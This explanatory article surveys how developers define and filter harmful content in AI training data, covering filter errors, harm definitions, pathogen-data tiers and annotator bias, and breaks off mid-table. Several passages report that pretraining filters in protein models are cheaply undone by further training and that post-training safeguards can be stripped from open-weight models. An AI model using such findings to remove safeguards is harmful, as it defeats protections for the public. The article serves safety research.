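# Defining harmful content and balancing over-filtering against under-filtering in safety datasets

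## Harm filters and their two kinds of error

A safety dataset is a collection of text that developers have filtered or labelled to make a language model safer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Text crawled from the web includes slurs, fraud scripts and instructions for making weapons alongside useful material, so developers remove some of it before training. They also collect labelled examples from which a model learns what to refuse. Both jobs need a cut-off and a harm definition, which is a written rule for which content counts as harmful and which similar content does not. In practice, every cut-off lets through some harmful material and excludes some harmless material.

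Safety datasets come in three forms. The largest is a cleaned training corpus, the text left after filtering a huge collection made up mostly of web pages. Models learn from this corpus during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The second is a much smaller set of requests paired with the responses the developer wants, such as a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and a full answer about how doctors treat nerve-agent poisoning. Developers use this set in post-training, the later stages in which they shape how a model behaves. The third is a set of texts labelled harmful or harmless, which is used to train a harm classifier to sort new texts. A developer can use the classifier as a guardrail model, which screens messages to and from a deployed chatbot, or to clean the training corpus. Labelling mistakes can therefore cause filtering mistakes in the corpus as well.

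Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are much harder to undo than mistakes in run-time controls such as guardrails. *Position* (2026), which warns that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, rates how hard each kind of control is to alter. Run-time controls are easy to change, but altering the pretraining data means training the model again, which takes a great deal of computing power and access to the whole training pipeline. The paper is about misuse, but the comparison also holds for honest errors. A developer can adjust a guardrail that blocks too much while the model stays in service, whereas a model whose pretraining filter removed too much lacks the knowledge until someone supplies it through further training or in the prompt.

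### The steps of filtering

Filtering a corpus usually takes five steps.

1. The developer writes the harm definition.
2. Annotators, who may be people or another language model, apply the definition to a sample of texts and label each one.
3. A detector scores every document in the corpus. The detector can be anything from a word list to a large language model; often it is a classifier trained on the labels from step 2.
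4. The developer sets a threshold, the score at or above which a document counts as harmful.
5. The developer removes the documents that reach the threshold.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran an existing classifier, SafeLM, over about 1.15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) to find harmful documents and attach short moral reflections to them. For comparison, they also trained a model with those documents filtered out. SafeLM rates each document's severity from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). The team set the threshold at 3, and 4.7% of the documents reached it, not counting duplicates. A threshold of 2 would have selected 12.9%, and a threshold of 5 only 1.0%.

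Some pipelines use two thresholds. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, has a toxicity filter that scores each sample on six dimensions and uses the highest score. The filter keeps samples below the lower threshold and removes those above the upper one, and a language model can review the rest. Because most samples are clear cases, this avoids most of the expensive calls to a language model. For clinical, legal or social-science text, the toolkit's documentation recommends raising the lower threshold from 0.1, the value in its example settings, to 0.2, because such text discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

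Removing documents leaves a gap in the training data, which researchers have to fill if they want to compare filtered and unfiltered models fairly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, replaced each removed document with a random one from the remaining text. Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents in their filtered model's training data but switched off learning on them.

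### Counting the errors

A false exclusion, or false positive, is harmless content that a filter treats as harmful. A missed harm, or false negative, is harmful content that the filter treats as harmless. Over-filtering means having many false exclusions, and under-filtering means having many missed harms.

Under-filtering and over-filtering both have costs. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and guardrails, includes sentences that illustrate each. Annotators marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse, including an advertisement for cannabis sweets that none of the audited pretraining filters had flagged. Models trained on such advertisements tend to reproduce their brand names and sales phrases. In another case, an annotator wanted to keep a sentence of practical advice because removing it would mean a "loss of health related infos for people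 with the condition."

To see how the errors add up, suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 0.5% (the base rate) are harmful. The detector flags 90% of the harmful documents and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged and removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the detector flags (4,500 of 5,000, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful (4,500 of 14,450, or 31%), so more than two thirds of what this filter removes is harmless. F1, a common summary of the two figures, is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high, and here it is 0.46. Accuracy, the share of all documents that the detector sorts correctly, is about 99%, which is lower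 than the 99.5% that a detector would reach by flagging nothing.

The low precision comes from the low base rate. The detector errs on only one harmless document in a hundred, but there are 199 harmless documents for every harmful one. It therefore flags about two harmless documents for each 0.9 of a harmful one that it catches. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless documents flagged by mistake, then

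precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *r* and *f* unchanged, precision would be 99% on a corpus that was half harmful, 83% at a base rate of 5%, and 4% at 0.05%. A developer who tests a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts will therefore measure a higher precision than the detector will achieve on the web. To reach 90% precision on the imaginary corpus with the same recall, the detector could flag only about one in every 2,000 harmless documents.

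Even with a precision of 31%, the filter in the example removes only 1% of the harmless text, and it cuts the harmful share from 0.5% to about 0.05%. Losing 1% of the harmless text would matter little if the losses were random, but false exclusions tend to cluster in text that resembles the harmful kind. If 9,000 of the 9,950 false exclusions came from the corpus's 30,000 medical documents, the corpus would lose 30% of those documents.

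Missed harms are harder to find than false exclusions. Someone who reads a random sample of the 14,450 removed documents will quickly find false exclusions, but the 500 missed documents are scattered among 985,050 harmless ones, so only about one in every 2,000 kept documents is harmful.

Precision on a real corpus can be far lower than in the example. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, regrade 975 documents that SafeLM had scored 5. Claude rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were lookups of who owns a web domain, piracy keywords, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. SafeLM had given this top score to 1.0% of all documents, so its false alarms at that score made up just under 1% of the corpus, about the same rate as the imaginary detector's. Its precision was lower because it had fewer correct hits.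 If the sample is typical, there were about 27 in every 100,000 documents, compared with 450 in the example. Severe text may have been that rare, or SafeLM may have missed much of it. We can't tell which from the audit, because every document in it had already scored 3 or more. The audit also relied on another model's grades as the standard of truth, and those contain errors too.

Minder and colleagues could tolerate this because, in their main experiment, a false alarm only attached a moral reflection to a harmless page. Where the filter deletes text, the developer has to decide how much of one error to accept to avoid the other. F1 is a poor guide to that decision because it counts a false exclusion and a missed harm as equally bad. In *DETER* (2026), researchers tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The threshold with the best F1 would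 have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. They chose a stricter one that removed 99% of those documents at a precision of 0.45 and discarded a fifth of the corpus's tokens. They did so because of earlier evidence that a model's knowledge of the unwanted subject improves quickly once even a few such documents get through. A developer with other priorities would choose a different threshold.

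### From word lists to weapons filters

Early filters were word lists. Google's C4 corpus of 2019 left out every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Word lists take little compute but ignore context, so developers added toxicity classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and score a passage as a whole. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to combine the two with a list of blocked web addresses. Developers later added filters for weapons-related knowledge. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used its classifiers to remove child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to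 *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for these models and also cut several biology datasets by about half.

Weapons content is harder to filter than toxic content. A slur is usually visible in the wording, but a protocol for growing a virus uses the same vocabulary as vaccine research, and much of the knowledge in it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Researchers therefore tend to state the aim in terms of knowledge. The filter should keep knowledge in the forget domain out of the model and leave knowledge in the retain domain intact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), medicine is the forget domain and related fields such as biology belong to the retain domain. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to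 train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

Interest in such filters grew with *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose models had not seen dual-use biology text in pretraining. The models withstood attempts to teach them this knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports, as a recent development, that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards into a model, but it also notes that web-scale datasets are hard to curate. Researchers still use word lists in their experiments. The list in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the paper describes it as too crude for a commercial training run.

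### Current practice

Filtering is by now an established safeguard at the companies that build the most capable models. A survey from August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, counts pretraining data filtering among five current practices. The others are post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies the governance of AI.)

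Developers differ considerably in what they filter for. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives privacy as the purpose of the filtering, which removed certain personal information and other sensitive data. The change may be more in wording than in practice.

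Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one of the newest large open-weight models, with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data from the corpus, but left detectors for individual harms to future models. Beam was therefore pretrained without a dedicated weapons filter. Reflection relied on post-training to handle harmful requests, and the same two kinds of error occurred there. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, while it complied with 81.5% of harmless ones and over-refused the rest.

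There is a case for that order of priorities. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4o System Card* that most of its effective safety measures come after pretraining, because a filter cannot deal with harms that depend on context. The case is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove much of what post-training added. That may be why filtering pretraining data is common for these models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. Some developers have cited it as a justification for releasing their weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the same research by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

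The research only partly supports that justification. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed nearly as good at predicting other proteins. But further training on the removed virus families restored the lost performance, for about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

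## Writing the definition of harm

Whether a filter has made a mistake depends on the definition of harm. Removing a virology textbook is correct if the definition covers everything about viruses, but it is a false exclusion if the definition covers only methods for making viruses more dangerous. Precision and recall measure how closely a detector follows a definition, so a developer can't use them to judge whether the definition is good.

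### Four choices

A definition of harm has to specify at least four things: whether it judges text by its wording or by how someone could use it, whether it exempts text that discusses a harm without promoting it, how severe a harm has to be, and how much related material it covers. These choices need to be different for offensive speech and hazardous instructions.

With offensive speech, most of the harm lies in the words. A page of racial abuse hurts the people it targets, and a model trained on such pages may repeat them. Hazardous instructions do no damage until someone follows them, so their definition has to be based on how people could use them. That is harder to judge because it depends on what the reader already knows and could find elsewhere. Even with speech, wording is an imperfect guide to harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a downloadable guardrail model, gives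 the example of "kill it in the market". The model's rules on violence have to allow for such figurative language, but its rules on CBRN weapons do not.

Whether offensive speech is harmful usually depends on the writer's stance. A historian can quote a Nazi pamphlet, and a newspaper can report what a politician shouted at a rally, without spreading hatred. With instructions, the level of detail matters much more than stance. An article that condemned a nerve agent but printed the full recipe would teach a model as much as a manual that endorsed its use.

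Developers can tolerate fewer missed documents when the possible harm is more severe. Offensive speech ranges from rudeness to incitement to murder, and the web contains so much of the milder kind that missing one more page of insults makes little difference. Missing a single weapons protocol may matter, partly because the possible harm is much larger and partly because, as *DETER* cautions, a few documents can teach a model much of a subject.

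How broad a rule on offensive speech should be depends largely on whose norms it follows. For hazardous instructions, the question is how much prerequisite knowledge the rule should also cover. Growing a virus requires a protocol, but also ordinary laboratory technique and, before that, some biology.

### Topical and toxic pages

Many detectors sort text into only two classes, safe and toxic, and so can treat an article about preventing suicide like a page that encourages it. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), adds a third class, topical, for pages that discuss a harm neutrally. Toxic pages promote the harm or help someone commit it, and safe pages have nothing to do with any of the scheme's five categories of harm.

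| Category | Topical pages | Toxic pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremist activity; education against hatred | Promotion of racial hatred; endorsement of terrorism; targeted harassment |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories; reporting on misinformation | Health disinformation; political radicalisation |
| Sexual content | Clinical sexual-health resources; artistic nudity | Sexual exploitation; pages that treat non-consensual acts as normal |
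| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity advice; debate on drug policy; ethical-hacking tutorials | Detailed guides to financial fraud; promotion of darknet markets |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes; clinical guidelines for eating disorders | Romantic accounts of suicide; pro-anorexia communities |

Mendu and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and the other two are cleaned corpora drawn from it. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of toxic pages, then the percentage of topical ones. A page can fall into more than one category, so the columns do not add up exactly.

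| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| All | 4.1 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 10.6 |

A filter based on subject would remove topical pages along with toxic ones, taking out up to 14.5% of FineWeb instead of 3.9%. In C4, it would remove more than three topical pages for every toxic one. Developers also have reason to want these topical pages. Both cleaned corpora have more topical text than Common Crawl because their quality filters removed shopping sites and left a larger share of news, health and law.

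The C4 column suggests what a definition based on wording can achieve. C4's list of obscenities left it with less than a quarter of Common Crawl's share of toxic sexual pages. Its share of toxic pages about illegal activities is almost the same as Common Crawl's, and its shares of hateful and ideological ones are slightly higher.

A model produced these percentages, and some are less reliable than others. On a test set of 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged as toxic were toxic. For self-inflicted harm, only 10 of the 17 pages it flagged were correct (a precision of 0.59), and the test set had just 12 toxic pages of that kind. The 1.6% figure for self-inflicted harm, FineWeb's largest toxic category, is therefore hard to trust.

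GPT-4o also had trouble with pages that only report an act of hatred or violence. Such pages often reprint the abuse they describe, so the reader has to work out whether the abuse is the writer's own or quoted. A smaller classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels inherited this weakness, and most of its false positives were reporting pages. The scheme itself also ignores offences particular to one culture, such as a page recommending head massages to readers who hold the head sacred. Its category of ideological harm includes misinformation, so someone has to decide what is true before applying it.

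The topical/toxic split suits offensive speech better than hazardous instructions. None of the five categories covers weapons, and judging text by its intent would work poorly for them. An ethical-hacking tutorial counts as topical because its purpose is legitimate, but a model trained on it still learns how to break into computers.

### Constitutions and severity tiers

A developer can define harm more precisely by writing a constitution, a document that describes in ordinary language what is forbidden and what is allowed. Anthropic used constitutions to generate training examples for its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of guardrails it described in 2025. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which Astroware AI published in July 2026, extends the method to a much wider range of harms. Its constitution has 29 parts covering harmful content and 17 covering harmless content, with 2,940 subcategories in total.

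Each harmful part has its own harmless boundary classes. The entry on arson lists terms that both arsonists and other people use, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate activities most likely to cause false alarms: fire investigation, forensic tests for accelerants and the teaching of fire science. A language model then writes pairs of requests that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in purpose. Keywords cannot separate the two requests, so the classifier has to learn the difference in purpose. Such boundary examples make up 48% of the 1.26 million training records. The 17 harmless parts cover everyday subjects such as programming, health and creative writing, to keep the guardrail from flagging ordinary requests.

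The constitution also assigns each harm to one of four severity tiers, which determine how much neighbouring material counts as harmless.

| Tier | Examples | Room for harmless neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | CBRN weapons, child sexual abuse material | Narrow |
| High | Violence, offensive hacking, firearms | Moderate |
| Moderate | Illegal drugs, fraud | Broad |
| Sensitive | Self-harm, hate speech | Depends on context; high risk of false alarms |

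Weapons knowledge and hate speech are at opposite ends of this scale. The constitution favors excluding doubtful content about nerve agents, even at the risk of excluding something harmless, but for hate speech it puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. The tiers only affect which training examples the developer makes, and the finished guardrail still classifies each request as either safe or unsafe.

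On average across seven public benchmarks, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its developers examined the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. They may be right, but whether a label is mistaken depends on the definition of harm, and the benchmarks were not labelled using HaloGuard's definition.

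A constitution written for a guardrail needs changes before it can serve as the rule for a pretraining corpus. *HaloGuard 1.0* focuses on a particular user's intent, but a document in a corpus has no user yet. Anyone who later uses the model can draw on what it learned from the document, so the rule has to consider the users with the worst intentions.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested a CBRN constitution on pretraining data at Anthropic. The team compared a large model that had the constitution in its prompt with a much smaller classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The prompted model did slightly better on test documents, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94. But the small classifier alone did better when the team pretrained new language models on the filtered data. It lowered the new models'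 scores on questions about weapons-related knowledge, whereas with the prompted model added as a second step, the scores rose slightly instead of falling.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model picks up the nuances of harm more easily from labelled examples than from a written rule. They also offer another explanation, that the test documents were written by another model and may differ from real web pages. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, a constitution that reads well and scores well on synthetic text can still fail as a filter. The same team found that an overly aggressive CBRN filter mainly caused losses in ordinary chemistry and biology.

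### A broad and a narrow definition of dangerous pathogen information

To see how much depends on scope, take a developer who wants to keep dangerous information about pathogens out of a language model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, provide a useful scale. They sort the data that biological AI models learn from into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL):

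- BDL-0 is everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data, and has no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.
- BDL-2 covers data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for families likely to infect humans.
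- BDL-4 covers data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics.

The levels rise as the data link a virus's genes more closely to its behaviour. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), training on such data could make dangerous pathogens easier to design. The worry is mainly about specialised models trained on DNA rather than chatbots, but a developer can adapt the lowest and highest levels to text.

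A broad definition, which starts at about BDL-1, might read: "Remove any document that explains the biology of viruses that infect humans or animals, or how scientists work with them." A narrow one, close to BDL-4, might read: "Remove any document that gives data or working methods for making a virus with pandemic potential spread faster, cause worse disease or escape immunity, whatever the author's purpose. Keep all other text about viruses."

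| Type of document | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Policy debate about funding risky research | Keep | Keep |
| Newspaper report on an outbreak | Doubtful | Keep |
| Undergraduate virology textbook | Remove | Keep |
| Review article on vaccine development | Remove | Keep |
| Public record of a virus's genome | Remove | Keep |
| Study linking particular genetic changes in a pandemic-capable virus to faster spread | Remove | Remove |
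| Detailed methods from an experiment that enhanced such a virus | Remove | Remove |

The broad definition is easier to apply, because a classifier that needs little compute can recognise virology and the doubtful cases are mostly popular writing. However, a model trained on the filtered data is little use to a medical student or a vaccine researcher. The narrow definition avoids this problem, but annotators need expertise to judge which viruses have pandemic potential and how much detail makes a method workable. They will therefore disagree about more labels for each document removed.

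The narrow definition also rests on the assumption that a model cannot work out the dangerous part from the material left in. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same assumption for biological data and acknowledge that it may be wrong. Several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone, without any data on its traits. If models can generalise that well from low-level data, the levels will need revision.

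*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a set of 542 expert-written biology prompts in three tiers. SecureBio thinks that developers should restrict the narrow, highest-risk topics, open the potentially risky ones to verified researchers, and leave everything else open to everybody. A company can do this with a deployed chatbot by checking who its users are and switching a guardrail off for some of them. A pretraining filter affects all future users equally, so developers must either remove the middle tier from the corpus or keep it for everyone.

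### How scope affected protein models

In an experiment published in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much the scope of a definition matters. They trained the same kind of protein model on data from which they had removed wider or narrower sets of viral proteins. Protein models suit this question because a public database records which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could apply each definition almost without error. With text, it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from the detector's mistakes.

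They defined six nested tiers. The four narrowest each cover a subset of viral proteins, and the widest, tier 0, adds non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

| Tier | What it contains | Share of training data removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 4.8% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
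| 4 | Viral pathogens of concern | Used for testing only |
| 5 | Influenza A | Used for testing only |

For tier 4, the team took human-infecting viruses that appear on either the export-control list of the Australia Group (an association of governments) or the US lists of dangerous agents. Applying this rule still required some judgement. They matched nine entries by hand, removed one false match, and added three viruses that cause disease in people but had no human host on record.

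The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test hid parts of a protein and scored the model's predictions of them by cross-entropy, which is higher when predictions are worse. At 650 million parameters, the tier-3 filter raised cross-entropy on viral proteins by 0.102 and the tier-0 filter raised it by 0.161. The tier-0 filter removed 42 times as many proteins but had only about 1.6 times the effect. On non-viral proteins, no filter changed the score by more than 0.008 at any model size. This is surprising for tier 0, because more than 80% of the proteins it removed were not viral.

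Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. In another test, the models ranked mutations by how much they would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory results. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's agreement with the laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the model trained without tier 1, it rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved equally.

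Most of the damage fell on human-infecting viruses that are not pathogens of concern, especially retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model filtered at tier 1, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in the prediction test. Unfiltered models had predicted this family best, so performance on it could drop more. In the mutation test, agreement fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the influenza family. A developer who looked only at the average over all viruses would overestimate how much the filter had weakened the model on influenza.

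When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the data, their models became worse at those families and changed little on the rest. This should reassure developers who worry that filtering will damage other capabilities, but it also means that a definition that leaves out a dangerous family gives almost no protection against it. Maiwald and colleagues think the result supports controls on particular kinds of data, since their models needed data from a family to become good at it.

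None of the filters was hard to undo. Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $80. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on pathogens of concern took less than half as much computing as restoring it on viruses that infect bacteria, and performance on influenza A had recovered by the first check. The $80 estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, but most viral sequences are public.

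Even tier 0 did almost no harm elsewhere in the experiment, which suggests that a broad definition has few drawbacks. I would be cautious about assuming the same is true for text.

Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter damaged ordinary chemistry and biology first. Language models draw on far more connections between subjects than protein models do. The tests also measured how well the models predicted proteins, not their ability to cause harm, and the team trained each model only once.

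### Who should decide

Each developer currently decides for itself what data to exclude. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, while those of the protein model ESM3-open removed a large set of viral proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress give part of this job to a new, independent Pathogen Data Board, whose experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would write rules for newly produced pathogen data.

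Under the proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review each classification within a guaranteed time. The Board would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to a neutral arbiter, and the rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. During a serious outbreak, the authorities would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

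Much of the BDL proposal responds to failures of earlier US research rules. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise policies that had scientists judge whether a more infectious pathogen was "reasonably anticipated", because the phrase is too vague to apply consistently. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They present the levels as a first draft, which the Board would have to turn into lists of virus families, data types and quantities. A larger gap is that the proposed rules would cover only new data, whereas the sequences Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their models were already public.

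Experts can probably agree on a list of dangerous viruses, but they are much less likely to agree on which speech is offensive or politically harmful, and a shared definition of such speech could itself do damage. *Position* argues that filtering works as well for a censor as for a safety team, because nothing in the method limits what counts as harmful. Word lists can remove particular facts or events, and better classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. A government that already requires companies to filter "harmful content" could censor more material just by broadening the term.

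The paper's evidence comes mainly from China. Rules from 2023 require AI output to reflect "socialist core values", and companies there reportedly filter training data with keyword lists based on those values. The regulator also reportedly requires each company to keep 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western chatbots also show signs of self-censorship when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped the text available for training.

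A definition of harm can also expand to include political content without a censor requiring it. The HaloGuard constitution lists "politically sensitive content" among its 29 harmful parts, in the same group as fraud and disinformation.

The best reply, which *Position* discusses, is that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning a model outright, as China has done with Western ones. If safety researchers gave up filtering, censors would keep those powers, but criminals could more easily use models to harm people, and people at risk of suicide would lose a layer of protection. The paper accepts that alignment research should continue for much the same reason. It gives less weight to the related argument that laws will prevent abuse, since many countries lack such laws and some governments would be the abusers.

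The reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon filtering, but it doesn't explain how outsiders can tell a safety filter from a political one. *Position* counts a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. Outsiders can apply either test only if they know the definition. For weapons, a very detailed definition could also tell readers what to look for, but developers can publish the rule without the material. Maiwald and colleagues described how they had built each tier, including the manual corrections, but withheld the filtered data and the model weights.

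## Labelling examples when people or facts are in dispute

To turn a definition of harm into labels, the developer expands it into guidelines with worked examples and usually gives each sample document to several annotators. Their answers rarely all match, so the developer combines them into a single label per document. The detector learns from most of these labels, and the developer uses the rest to measure its precision and recall. A mistake that annotators make consistently therefore affects both the training and the test labels. If they mark a harmless kind of text as harmful, the detector learns to flag it, and the test counts those flags as correct.

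Annotators go wrong for different reasons with each kind of harm. Two careful people can read the same joke and disagree about whether it is offensive. A false claim about a vaccine may look just like a true one, so its label depends on facts outside the text, and those facts can change. Hazardous instructions usually have a correct label, but few people know enough to assign it.

### How annotators differ on offensive speech

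Annotators who don't know a dialect can mistake ordinary speech for abuse. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found signs of this in two collections of tweets widely used to train hate-speech detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Crowdworkers had more often labelled tweets offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one) when the tweets were more likely to be in this dialect.

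The team then trained a classifier on the smaller collection. It wrongly flagged 46% of the tweets in African American English that the crowdworkers themselves had labelled inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

The correlations alone don't prove that the labels were wrong, since the dialect tweets in these collections may have been ruder than average. A labelling experiment gave better evidence. Without context, crowdworkers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The wording of the question made a bigger difference, as workers without context said the tweet offended them personally in only 26.9% of answers.

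Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who thought hate speech did more harm rated them as more racist (0.53). More conservative annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic. A pool of annotators with a particular outlook can thus both miss racist posts and exclude harmless ones. Only five of the 15 posts were anti-Black, but a second study with 571 posts and 173 annotators found associations in the same direction.

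More recent work suggests that harm ratings depend much more on the text than on the annotator. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while annotators' traits explained about 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. The requests covered many harms besides offensive speech, and their wide range of severity left less variation for traits to explain.

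In this study, liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings than conservative ones, but in the 2021 study they rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than conservatives did. No group is consistently stricter than another, so a developer can't correct for a skewed pool by adjusting everyone's scores by a fixed amount.

Li and colleagues found the most disagreement over requests of moderate to fairly high severity. One such request asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A developer who tests annotators only on obvious abuse and small talk will see high agreement but learn little about such cases.

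### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement: differences in values, mistakes in carrying out the task, and gaps in the guidelines. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each annotator, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted the person's labels from the content of the conversation, then compared these rules with ones fitted to experts' labels.

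Some annotators had misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something hateful, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others had noticed that the guidelines did not specify whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Judgements also differed between age groups. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied warmly before moving on to Mount Everest, Millennials considered the reply unsafe more often than older annotators did.

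A developer can retrain annotators who misread the task and rewrite guidelines that leave a case open, but when annotators disagree because their values differ, the developer has to decide whose view the dataset should follow. In practice these causes overlap. For example, deciding whether changing the subject is safe enough fills a gap in the guidelines, but it also favours some annotators' values over others'.

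### Guidelines that enforce one view or record many

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a developer should decide in advance how to handle annotators' differing views. Prescriptive guidelines tell annotators to apply one written rule, whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own opinions, as in a survey.

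The team tested the difference on 200 tweets with three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, another applied detailed criteria for hate speech, and a control group had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
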